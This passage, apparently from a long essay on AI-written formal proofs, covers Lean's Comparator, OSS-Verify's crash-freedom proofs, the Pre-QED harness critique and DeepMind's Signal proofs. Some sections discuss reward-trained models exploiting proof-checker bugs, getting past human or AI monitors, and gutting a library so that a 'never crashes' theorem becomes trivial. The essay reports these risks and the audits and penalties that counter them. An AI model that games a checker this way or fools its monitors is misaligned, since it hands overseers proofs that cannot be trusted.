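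Comparator runs the submitted code only in a sandbox, which is meant to protect the rest of the computer, and the kernel receives the proof as plain data that can't run code. Lean's *Comparator* lists the remaining assumptions: the sandbox must contain the code, the trusted copy must be right, and the kernel must be correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, a second checker, only one of the two checkers has to be correct.

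Comparator blocks some attacks on the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it requires running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. The Collatz bug, fixed six days later, was worse because it could be exploited even through Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

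Some tasks also ask the submitter to supply a definition, and Comparator can't check whether it is sensible. For example, a task might ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an "answer", which should be "true" or "false". A submitter could give the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation tells users to have someone review such definitions.

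In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof will fool the experts within a year. To count, a flawed proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it. The flaw must then go unnoticed for at least 48 hours.

Max expects this because AI companies have good reason to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. Models trained by reward often learn to cheat, which here would mean exploiting the checker. A model that learned to get past both the checker and its human or AI monitors could probably deceive people elsewhere too, and this possibility worries both authors more than the false theorem itself.

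Thomas also expects AI models to find and exploit more bugs, but doubts that they can hide an exploit for two days. Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof, and an exploit that gets past one check usually fails another. For example, writing out the faulty definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error. Thomas is less sure that people would find small exploits in enormous proofs, now that AI models can write 100 million lines of code.

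Most of the known exploits came from people looking for bugs, often with AI help, so they are weak evidence about what models will do unprompted. Checker bugs are also easier to recover from than bad specifications. Once developers fix the checker, anyone can rerun it on old proofs, whereas a corrected specification may need a new proof or a different program.

### De Moura's verified stack and Keles's objection

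De Moura sees lean-zip as the start of a much larger project, in which people and AI would rebuild, with proofs, the software that everything else depends on: cryptography, core libraries, databases, the code that reads web data, and compilers and runtimes. A database, for example, would come with a proof that a crash during a write can't corrupt it. De Moura argues that such parts can be combined safely because each is proved against a specification it shares with the parts it connects to, an assurance that testing the parts separately can't give.

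The overflow in Lean's runtime supports this argument. The runtime worked only for array lengths below some limit, but nobody had written the limit down. An attempt to prove the runtime correct for all lengths would have failed at the addition that overflowed. If the developers had then proved it correct only for smaller lengths, every program that used the runtime would have needed a proof that its arrays stayed below the limit. But shared specifications help only with the properties they cover. Two parts could each meet a specification that omits memory use and together still run out of memory.

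In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about formal verification, but points out that people still have to review everything except the proof: the definitions, the models of the machine, and the prover. These are all hard to check, and a mistake in any of them can undermine the proof's claim about every possible input. A bug report is easier to check because it claims only that one input goes wrong, and anyone can try that input.

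People trusted the claim that seL4 and CompCert were "formally verified" partly because experts had reviewed these systems and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, which makes that kind of review harder to sustain. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which properties they have proved and what they had to trust.

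De Moura's slides describe lean-zip's code as proved correct, but the theorem on the same slide would also hold for a program that never compresses anything. The essay's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is therefore too strong.

De Moura partly addresses the difficulty of reviewing specifications by suggesting that a slow, obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. People can find mistakes in the slow program by running it on examples, which is the kind of ordinary testing that Keles trusts. This specification would define the correct output, but not how much memory the fast program may use.

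Keles adds that correctness is harder to define for software closer to the user. A database can have a precise specification, but much of what makes a user interface good is a matter of taste. Since de Moura's list contains mostly the lower layers, the two disagree more about what to call the result than about where to use proofs. Keles also favours making the trusted base smaller, for example by proving properties of compiled programs instead of their source code. A proof of memory safety for the whole compiled program would also have had to cover the faulty addition in Lean's runtime.

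## Crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem released proofs that compiled programs from 123 open-source libraries never crash. Claude wrote the proofs for the project, called OSS-Verify, and according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. OSS-Verify works on libraries as they are, without requiring their developers to add anything, whereas for lean-zip Claude had to write a new version of zlib in Lean.

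The specifications came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. For each library, OSS-Fuzz needs a fuzz harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to the library through a fixed series of calls. The harness for an image library, for example, might open the bytes as an image file, decode it and close it. OSS-Fuzz runs the harness on as many strings as time allows and reports any that cause a crash. The OSS-Verify proofs show that none of the more than 2^500,000,000 strings shorter than 64 MB can cause a crash.

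### From a fuzz harness to a theorem

*Pre-QED*, a critique of OSS-Verify by fuzzing researchers at the National University of Singapore, also explains how the project works. OSS-Verify first compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. The program contains its own copy of all the code it needs, such as the standard C library, so its behavior depends only on its machine code, the processor and the operating system.

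When a C program writes past the end of a buffer, it often keeps running with corrupted data. To prevent this, the compiler adds two sets of runtime checks, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. They stop the program when it uses memory it shouldn't or does something the C standard leaves undefined. OSS-Fuzz uses the same checks to expose hidden errors. Because of these checks, a proof that the program never crashes also covers memory errors.

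A tool then combines the program with Theorem's formal semantics of RISC-V and of Linux processes to generate the theorem. The theorem states that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB and for every memory layout and operating system response that these semantics allow. This also rules out infinite loops, which a fuzzer can only flag as possible when a run takes too long.

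Finally, Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is typically about 600,000 lines long. That is about 33 lines per instruction.

Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original input. A proof that this harness never crashes includes a round-trip theorem like lean-zip's. But the library's developers wrote the harness for testing, without knowing that it would determine what OSS-Verify proves.

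The 64 MB limit can also hide bugs. The overflow in binary search occurs only with arrays of about a billion entries, which take up at least a gigabyte. If a harness filled the array from its input, the theorem would be true of the faulty code and Claude could prove it. The limit is a parameter that the team can raise, but they then have to regenerate the theorem and redo the proof.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

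The seL4 team first proved its C code correct and had to deal with the compiler separately. A proof about machine code makes that separate step unnecessary. If the compiler introduces a bug that could crash the program, the bug is in the machine code that Claude has to prove safe, so the proof cannot succeed. The proof also doesn't need a formal semantics of C, which has many undefined operations.

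Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two more reasons to work on machine code. A model of machine code is simpler than a model of a programming language, which makes the trusted base smaller. The same model works for programs from many compilers and languages, and for handwritten machine code.

In exchange, the trusted base includes the semantics of the processor and a model of how Linux runs a program. According to OpenNET, these leave out threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), dynamic linking (loading libraries when the program starts) and faulty hardware. A library that is safe in the model could still fail when two threads use it at once.

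Proofs about machine code are also longer. In binary search, the source code compares A[mid] with the key in one expression. The processor multiplies mid by the size of an entry, adds the address where the array starts, loads the number stored there and compares it with the key. The machine code doesn't record that A is an array of n entries, so the proof has to establish that the address lies inside the right block of memory. The extra length would have been a serious drawback when people wrote proofs by hand, but it matters less now that Claude writes them.

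Only people who run the exact program that Claude verified can avoid trusting the compiler, and hardly anyone runs it. Leip quotes the OSS-Verify team's caveat that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. OSS-Verify uses RISC-V and a smaller C library called musl. An ordinary user's copy also lacks the sanitizers' checks. Because its machine code is different, the user still has to trust the compiler that produced it. The proof is still good evidence about that copy, since most memory errors are in the source code, which both versions share.

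Leip works at the security company Zellic, which is developing similar proofs for x86 with a partner, V12. Zellic and V12 started in September 2026 and have released a model in Lean and a proof that covers a small x86 program from start to exit. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

Much of the difficulty comes from glibc. Before it reaches its own code, a simple C program runs about ten times as many different instructions on x86 with glibc as on RISC-V with musl. Part of that start-up code compares two strings. Musl's version has 14 instructions, while the glibc version selected for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

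The theorem assumes one model of processor, a single thread and no dynamic linking. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, although it limits what the program may do before crashing. Proofs about the software most people run are therefore still at an early stage.

### Bugs and patches

If Claude can't finish a proof, it may need a better argument, or the theorem may be false because the library has a bug. OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs this way. Some of them appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. Fuzzing is unlikely to find those, because a fuzzer can test far fewer inputs when they are that long. A proof has to cover long inputs too, so Claude can't finish it without dealing with the faulty line. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, which is now listed in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities.

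Claude then patches the library, the tool generates a new theorem from the patched program, and Claude proves that theorem instead. Claude could cheat by removing most of what the library does to make the theorem easy to prove. For example, a library that rejects every file never crashes. "Never crashes" is a useful specification for a program that people already rely on, because they know from experience that it does its job, but it requires almost nothing of a program that the prover may rewrite.

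To discourage this, OSS-Verify penalizes patches and gives Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. The team also logs and audits every patch. Suppose a library crashes on images with a width of zero. If Claude proves that its patch changes the library's behavior only for those images, a reviewer knows that the library handles all other images as before. Claude could not prove this for a patch that rejected every image, because that patch would also change the results for images that worked before. Reviewers need to read patches without such a proof more closely.

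The theorem is then about the patched library. Users still have the bug until the library's developers accept a fix and the users install it.

### Proofs against a published standard

The project also included two experiments with more demanding specifications. In one, according to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Unlike lean-zip's round-trip theorem, such a proof rules out matching errors in the compressor and decompressor, provided the formal version of the standard is accurate.

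In the other experiment, AI generated a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language. A proof in Verus shows that it follows a formal semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest, roughly 850 programs, involved known edge cases.

The new interpreter provably follows the semantics, so when the interpreter and CPython disagree, the semantics usually describes CPython incorrectly. The random programs therefore tested the specification rather than the interpreter. This is a practical way to check a specification when a trusted program already exists, but it only finds mistakes that the random programs trigger.

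### The size of the proofs

OSS-Verify proved 239 theorems, one for each harness, or entry point. The guarantees apply to these entry points and not to the libraries as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but Keles puts the total at a billion. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million.

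At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, writing 180 million lines by hand would take about 18,000 person-years, which shows why nobody attempted it. The comparison exaggerates the reasoning involved, though, because proofs about machine code contain many small, repetitive steps.

Claude's work still costs money, since AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. If a line of proof takes ten tokens, the finished proofs alone contain nearly two billion tokens, and Claude must have used many more on failed attempts and on reading its own files. *Pre-QED* lists a lower token cost among the things needed to make verifying a library as routine as fuzzing it. Reusing proofs is an obvious way to save tokens, because many of the 239 programs contain the same functions from the C library, and a proof about such a function would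 ideally work in every program that contains it.

### A correct proof of a faulty library

The main criticism in *Pre-QED* is that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification, because it was only meant to feed random data to a library efficiently. It usually makes the same calls in the same order, but other programs may use the library differently.

The paper illustrates this with a small made-up library that reads data in pieces. A program opens the data and receives a handle, which records the size of the data and the current position. Each read copies some bytes into the program's buffer and moves the position forward. In simplified form, the read function is:

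```
read(handle, buffer, len):
    if handle.pos >= handle.size:  return 0
    if len > handle.size:          len = handle.size
    copy len bytes, starting at handle.pos, to buffer
    handle.pos = handle.pos + len
    return len
```

The third line is meant to stop the function from reading past the end of the data, but it compares len with the size of all the data. It should compare len with the amount left, which is handle.size − handle.pos.

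The fuzz harness opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes the handle. The position is 0 during the read, so the amount left equals the total size and the faulty line computes the correct value. A prover can therefore show that the harness never crashes on any input.

Suppose a program opens 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice. This is a correct use of the function, which is meant to be called repeatedly. The first read copies bytes 0 to 39 and moves the position to 40. The second read should copy only the remaining 24 bytes. But 40 is less than 64, so the function doesn't reduce len, and it copies bytes 40 to 79. The data ends at byte 63, so the last 16 bytes come from whatever follows in memory, which could include a password.

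The proof is valid, but anyone who hears that the library is "verified" will probably assume that reading twice is safe. The specification excludes many real bugs, so it isn't vacuous, but it covers only one way of using the library.

The severity of the problem depends on how a program calls the library. An attacker usually controls the data, for example by sending a malicious file, and the theorem covers all data under 64 MB. The program's developer decides the order of the calls. If the program makes the same calls as the harness, the proof gives real protection. If it reads the data in pieces, even a harmless file could trigger the bug, and an attacker could exploit it.

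### How much of each library the harnesses use

OSS-Verify has published its proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries. For 29 of these, the Singapore researchers counted how many of the functions that a library offers to other programs appear in its fuzz harness. The average was 22.1%. They then built their own harnesses, which they call verification harnesses, and these reached 89.3%. Some of the libraries in *Pre-QED* are:

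| Library | Purpose | Functions in the fuzz harness | Functions in the verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgif | Writes GIF images | 100% | 100% |
| zlib | Compresses data | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | Compresses data | 33.3% | 100% |
| zstd | Compresses data | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | Captures network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON data | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | Caches web pages | 0.7% | 71.7% |

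These percentages are a rough measure. A function missing from the harness may still run if another function calls it, and many of the missing functions may be rarely used. But a harness can also include every function and call each only once, in a fixed order. The fuzz harness for the made-up library includes all three of its functions but misses the bug.

The researchers also used their harnesses for ordinary fuzzing and found new bugs. This is better evidence that fuzz harnesses miss real bugs than the made-up example is, although the paper doesn't describe the bugs or their severity.

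### Harnesses for every legal order of calls

A verification harness uses its input to decide which calls to make and what data to pass. The harness for the made-up library reads two bytes for each call. One byte selects whether to open, read or close, and the other gives a length. Different inputs therefore produce different series of calls, and a theorem about all inputs covers all of these series. Inputs under 64 MB allow up to about 32 million calls.

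The harness keeps track of whether a handle is open and skips any call that would break the library's rules. If it made calls at random, it might close the same handle twice, which could crash the program. A crash caused by this misuse would make the theorem false even if the library had no bugs.

The researchers write the rules about order in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The rule that a program may read only from an open handle becomes:

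```
(not read W open)  and  G(close → X(not read W open))
```

"A W B" means that A holds until B happens, or forever if B never happens. G means "always", and X means "from the next step on". The first part therefore forbids reading before the first open, and the second forbids reading after a close until the next open. Other rules concern values rather than order, such as the rule that the length of a read must not exceed the size of the buffer.

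One AI agent studies the library's code and documentation. A second writes the harness and improves it until it reaches as much of the library as possible. A third writes the temporal rules, which another model reviews. A final step checks that the harness enforces the rules. The researchers then reviewed each harness by hand, mostly for code quality and whether it tries the legal orders of calls instead of one fixed scenario. They also checked the allowed calls against the documentation, and did not have to rewrite any harness.

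This review matters because the harness is now the specification. If the agents misread the documentation and forbid a legal series of calls, the proof will not cover those calls, and nothing in it will reveal the gap. The paper's example harness has two such gaps. It stores each length in one byte, so it never opens more than 255 bytes of data. It also limits each read length to the remainder after dividing by 64, so it never reads more than 63 bytes at a time. The rules allow a read of exactly 64 bytes, and the original fuzz harness makes one. Both gaps are easy to fix once noticed, but they contradict the paper's claim that a proof about such a harness covers every well-behaved program.

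The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too large to review properly. These are among the libraries where a hidden bug could do the most damage, so the need for human review significantly limits the method. Several smaller harnesses would be easier to review, but they would miss bugs that arise only when a program combines functions covered by different harnesses.

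### Why these harnesses are harder to prove

Each run of a fuzz harness makes a fixed series of calls to a freshly opened library, so a prover can follow them. A verification harness can make millions of calls, and each one may depend on what the earlier ones did. The proof therefore needs an invariant, as it does for the loop in binary search.

For the made-up library, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the size of the data. It holds after opening, when the position is 0. If the read function limits len to size − pos, the new position, pos + len, is at most the size. The invariant therefore holds after every read, and every copy stays within the data. In the faulty version, the second read moves the position to 40 + 40 = 80, past the size of 64, so the proof fails at that read and exposes the bug.

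In a real library, the invariant also has to describe linked structures in memory, which part of the program must free each buffer, and what state the library is in. It has to match the harness's records too. For example, any handle the harness has marked as open must point to valid memory. The agent then has to prove that if the invariant holds and the caller follows the rules, each function finishes without an error and preserves the invariant.

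This work is done on machine code, which lacks the names and types that would help a person find the invariant. *Pre-QED* suggests that agents may have to recover some of them from the source code. The compiler would stay outside the trusted base because Rocq would still check the finished proof against the machine code, so a wrong guess from the source would only waste the agent's time.

Finding invariants was most of the work in seL4's first refinement step, so finding them is likely to be a much harder test for AI than the fuzz harnesses were. The agents working on xv6 have written specifications and proofs for an operating system, but that is a single project, and OSS-Verify would need new invariants for each of its libraries. The Singapore researchers have not proved their harnesses and have released all 29 as challenges for other teams.

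## Proofs about Signal's encryption code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs that compiled code from libsignal keeps messages secret and prevents forgery, in some cases even after an attacker has stolen keys. Its researchers produced the proofs with a system called AlphaProof Code. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the Signal Protocol, variants of which protect messages in Signal, WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger. The proofs cover a much richer kind of property than a theorem like OSS-Verify's, which a messaging app could satisfy while sending every message unencrypted, as long as it never crashed.

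In *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) used two verification tools to check the design of a new version of Signal's handshake, found some issues, and worked with Signal's developers to improve it. But programmers can still make mistakes when implementing a sound design. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe their proofs as the first to connect security guarantees about a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

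### From a security goal to an accepted proof

The work starts with a goal in English, for example that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. People guide an AI agent as it turns the goal into a formal specification in Lean, then review and approve the specification. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped prepare the specifications, while Gemini agents wrote the proofs.

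The theorems are about machine code, as in OSS-Verify, so the proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct. The system instead needs a formal semantics of AArch64, the instruction set of the 64-bit ARM processors in nearly all phones. In this semantics, additions can overflow as they do on a real processor.

A team of prover agents then searches for proofs without human guidance. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification, so a proof of an easier statement is rejected. This check depends on the kernel being sound, and the kernel was unsound until developers fixed the Collatz bug in July.

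### How Signal's keys change

A Signal conversation begins with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a secret key over a network that anyone may be watching. Part of it is a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the public numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks the secret number 3, divides 5^3 by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10. Bob picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5^7, which is 17. Alice then computes the remainder of 17^3, Bob computes the remainder of 10^7, and both get 14. An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17 but needs one of the secret numbers to get 14. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could try every possible secret number. Signal instead uses elliptic curves, with far too many possibilities to try.

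A large quantum computer could work out the secret numbers, so an attacker might record messages now and decrypt them years later. PQXDH therefore adds another secret, which the phones exchange by a method meant to resist quantum computers, and derives the first key from both.

After the handshake, the phones use a new key for every message. Each phone holds a chain key, C0. A one-way function turns C0 into a new chain key, C1, and a message key, M1. The phone encrypts the message with M1 and then deletes M1 and C0. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) explains that nobody can then calculate earlier keys from later ones. A thief who copies the phone's keys after the fifth message gets C5, which is enough to compute M6 and M7 but not M5.

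To shut the thief out again, the phones attach new Diffie-Hellman values to their messages and mix the resulting secrets into later keys. The thief has C5 but doesn't know the new secret numbers. This combination is called the Double Ratchet. In 2025 Signal added a third part, SPQR, which serves the same purpose with a method meant to resist quantum computers. PQShield, a company that helped develop SPQR, calls the result the Triple Ratchet in *Diving into Signal’s New Post-Quantum Protocol*.

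### The properties proved

The theorems cover four main properties:

- Handshake secrecy means that only the two phones can compute the key they agree on.
- Authentication means that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, Alice's phone really sent it, and nobody changed it on the way.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys can't decrypt messages from before the theft.
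- Post-compromise security means that after a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the phones have exchanged new secrets that the thief doesn't know.

Each of these guarantees holds only under certain conditions. A thief who immediately uses Bob's stolen keys could impersonate Bob and exchange the new secrets with Alice, and the conversation would not recover. A theorem about post-compromise security has to exclude this case, so its specification must track which keys the attacker has stolen, when, and what the attacker did next. Forward secrecy protects only the encrypted messages that an attacker recorded on the network. If Bob's phone still displays last year's messages, anyone who can unlock the phone can read them.

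Binary search can be specified in two sentences, but specifying the properties proved about libsignal requires a model of an intelligent opponent. People could write that specification because cryptographers have spent decades working out what "secret" should mean and finding attacks that earlier definitions missed. Nobody has done comparable work on the harms that an AI system might cause, so the libsignal proofs are stronger evidence that AI can prove code meets a complex specification than that people can write such a specification for a new field.

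### Symbolic proofs

A symbolic proof treats cryptography as perfect. Messages are expressions rather than strings of bits, and enc(m, k) stands for the message m encrypted with the key k. The attacker can derive new expressions from known ones by rules such as these:

```
from m and k,           derive enc(m, k)
from enc(m, k) and k,   derive m
from a and g^b,         derive g^(ab)
```

The last rule is the Diffie-Hellman calculation, where g is the public number. *ProVerif Verification*, positive-intentions' documentation for a small messaging project, describes the usual attacker in this model, who can intercept, change and send messages but can't break the cryptography. No rule lets the attacker recover m from enc(m, k) without k.

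As with binary search, the proof needs an invariant. For a single secret message m, the invariant could be that the attacker doesn't know k and has m only in encrypted form, under k. The attacker can't apply the decryption rule to m without k, and the other rules leave m encrypted. The invariant therefore holds however many steps the attacker takes, as long as the phones never send k or unencrypted m. For libsignal, the proof has to show that the machine code meets this kind of condition.

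A key in this model is just a symbol, so it has no length. A protocol with four-digit keys could have a valid symbolic proof of secrecy even though an attacker could try all 10,000 keys instantly.

### Computational proofs

In a computational proof, messages and keys are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program with a limited amount of computing time. Such a program could always guess correctly, so cryptographers can't prove that it never succeeds, and they define secrecy as a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to say which. A blind guess is right half the time, and the theorem gives an upper bound on how much more often the attacker can be right.

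For a single message, the proof could go as follows.

1. Replace the key from the Diffie-Hellman exchange with a random one. If this changed the attacker's success rate by more than a tiny amount δ, anyone could use the attacker's program to distinguish Diffie-Hellman secrets from random numbers. The proof assumes that nobody can do that.
2. With a random key, the attacker can beat a blind guess only by breaking the cipher. The proof assumes that this adds no more than another tiny amount, ε.
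3. The attacker's success rate in the original game is therefore at most 1/2 + δ + ε.

This kind of argument is called a reduction because it reduces the protocol's security to the difficulty of well-studied problems. More keys mean more replacements, and the amounts add up. If each of a million keys adds 2^−100, the total is about 2^−80, which is still negligible. Unlike a symbolic proof, this one would fail for four-digit keys, because a program could break the assumption about the cipher by trying them all.

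People can easily make mistakes in long arguments of this kind. According to Antipov, the DeepMind team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier published academic analysis of the Double Ratchet while working on libsignal. These were in the analysis, not in Signal's code.

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports ten theorems. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes two kinds of proof. Computational proofs show that the handshake together with the Triple Ratchet keeps messages confidential and authentic against attackers with ordinary computers, with forward secrecy and post-compromise security. A symbolic proof shows that the handshake's key stays secret from an attacker who gets a quantum computer in the future.

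The quantum result is limited. A symbolic model can represent a quantum computer with a rule that derives a from g^a, while still treating the post-quantum method as perfect. A proof in such a model shows that the handshake combines its two secrets properly, so breaking Diffie-Hellman alone does not break the handshake. It is not evidence that the post-quantum method resists quantum computers.

### What people had to read

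The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and AArch64 semantics, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. That is 250 lines of proof for every line that people have to trust. (The page summary of DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, mentions only "over three million lines".)

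Antipov reports that five people directed the agents for four weeks. The proofs cover about 560 KB of code, or 140,000 instructions. They average about 46 lines per instruction, compared with roughly 33 in a typical OSS-Verify proof.

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to the project, and a commenter asked who was going to read six million lines. Lean's kernel checks those lines, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to read the 26,000 trusted lines, about three times as many as in seL4's C code. If a careful reader manages 100 lines an hour, an outsider checking the result alone would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Five people splitting the lines would need 52 hours each, which fits into a four-week project.

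Some of this reading is easier to back up with tests. Reviewers can test the AArch64 semantics by running an instruction on a real processor and comparing the results, much as the OSS-Verify team compared two Python interpreters. They can't test a definition of forward secrecy this way, because there is no device to compare it with. The AArch64 semantics can also be reused for other programs on the same kind of processor, so the same review is useful for more than one program.

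Some mistakes in a specification are also harder to notice than others. If the specification requires something that libsignal doesn't do, the agents can't finish the proof, and somebody looks into it. But if it requires too little, the proof succeeds, so the mistake can go unnoticed. For example, a mistake in the conditions of the forward secrecy theorem could mean that no conversation ever meets them all, which would make the theorem vacuous. One safeguard is to also prove that an ordinary conversation meets the conditions.

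According to DeepMind's announcement, which Schneier quotes, human experts reviewed every specification. Expert review helps but is not reliable on its own. An audit of the CLEVER benchmark found errors in half of its human-written specifications, which were for short exercises. The DeepMind team had more reason to be careful, since the specifications were the main thing they had to get right, but their specifications were also far harder.

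The agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. If "codebase" means all the Lean code, the marked part is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the size of the trusted part. The marks help direct people's attention, but they can't replace a full reading of the trusted lines. An agent that got a definition wrong when drafting it could easily make the same mistake when auditing it. An ordinary program can list every definition that a theorem's statement depends on, and people need to read all of those whether or not an agent has marked them.

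### Two old bugs put back

To test whether the specifications would catch real mistakes, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago into test versions of the program. One made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two people reconnected. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version violated one of the symbolic theorems, as EconoTimes reports.

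Refuting a theorem is much better than failing to find a proof, which might only mean the agents needed more time. An attack in the symbolic model is a particular series of steps, so one can refute a theorem by giving the steps and showing that the program and the rules allow them. In the computational model, one would have to construct an attacking program and show that it succeeds often enough.

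The test shows that the specifications are strong enough to rule out these two bugs. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team chose them knowing what was wrong with them. The test also provides little evidence about the computational theorems, since both violations were symbolic. In a more demanding test, people who had not seen the specifications would insert many new bugs, including subtle ones, and count how many of the faulty versions the agents could still "prove" secure.

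The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they covered, which is unsurprising because specialists had studied the code for years. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes joint work with Signal on SPQR, from early in its design through its implementation. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the new proofs increased his confidence in the code. Proofs like these would probably reveal more bugs in a library that had received less scrutiny.

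### One test program and its assumptions

The proofs are about libsignal-cli, a small command-line program that the team built around version 0.105.4 of libsignal. It sets up conversations between two people and exchanges their messages. Hardly anyone uses it, which is also true of OSS-Verify's fuzz harnesses. The team compiled it for Linux on 64-bit ARM processors, and the results should apply to Signal's phone apps only if those apps run the protocol code unchanged.

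The proofs don't cover group chats, conversations across several devices, or side-channel attacks, such as measuring how long an encryption takes or how much power it uses. WhatsApp has its own software, and Antipov mentions a 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp's web version.

Leaving out key generation is a more serious gap, since every secrecy theorem assumes that the attacker can't guess the keys. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how the makers of Debian, a version of Linux, once made a faulty change to the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers guess its keys. If the same thing happened to Signal's keys, all ten theorems would still be true, but an attacker could read the messages.

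The proofs also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound. Some of these assumptions are mathematical, such as that Diffie-Hellman secrets look random to an attacker. Other projects have worked on the separate question of whether the code for the building blocks computes the right values. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes CryptoProver, a system that proved the elliptic-curve library used in Signal correct within hours, without changing its code. People had to supply the specifications of the library's main functions and a set of trusted facts. CryptoProver's proofs don't cover the library's faster versions for processors that can handle several numbers at once.

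The SymCrypt project has verified similar building blocks in Microsoft's library, including ML-KEM, a post-quantum method. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of AI-written proof, at a few dollars per line of Rust code. These theorems show that the code calculates what the published standards prescribe, but they don't rule out an attacker being able to read something. They are also about source code, so combining them with the libsignal theorems would require showing that both sets of proofs use the same definitions and that the compiler preserved the properties proved about the source.

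Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the protocol and its Rust code. It is a joint effort of Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the nonprofit that develops Lean, according to slides from Lean (2026). If the project's team writes its specifications independently of DeepMind's, comparing the two sets could reveal mistakes that reviewers missed, as happened with CLEVER.

DeepMind has not published the cost of its four weeks of computing. Google told the magazine WIRED that the method needs a lot of computing power, and Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was still "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* repeats these remarks.

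Many attacks on private messages don't involve breaking encryption. Someone might trick a user into linking a stranger's device to the account, and under the protocol that device is a legitimate recipient of the messages. A user might also start a conversation with an impostor's key. The authentication theorem guarantees that messages come from whoever holds a certain key, but not that the holder is the person the user thinks it is. In August 2026 Signal added an automatic check of people's keys, which the proofs don't cover.

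The proofs also don't cover what Signal's servers record. In October a US grand jury subpoenaed Signal for information about four phone numbers, only one of which had an account. Signal handed over the time the account was created and the date it last connected, according to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats…* (2026). If the servers had also logged who wrote to whom, Signal could have revealed much more, and all ten theorems would still have held.

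## Proofs about neural networks

Ordinary code sets a neural network's weights during training and later runs the network. Programmers wrote this code and know what it should do, so proofs about it resemble the ones about zlib or libsignal. Proofs about what the trained weights compute need other methods.

### The code that trains a network

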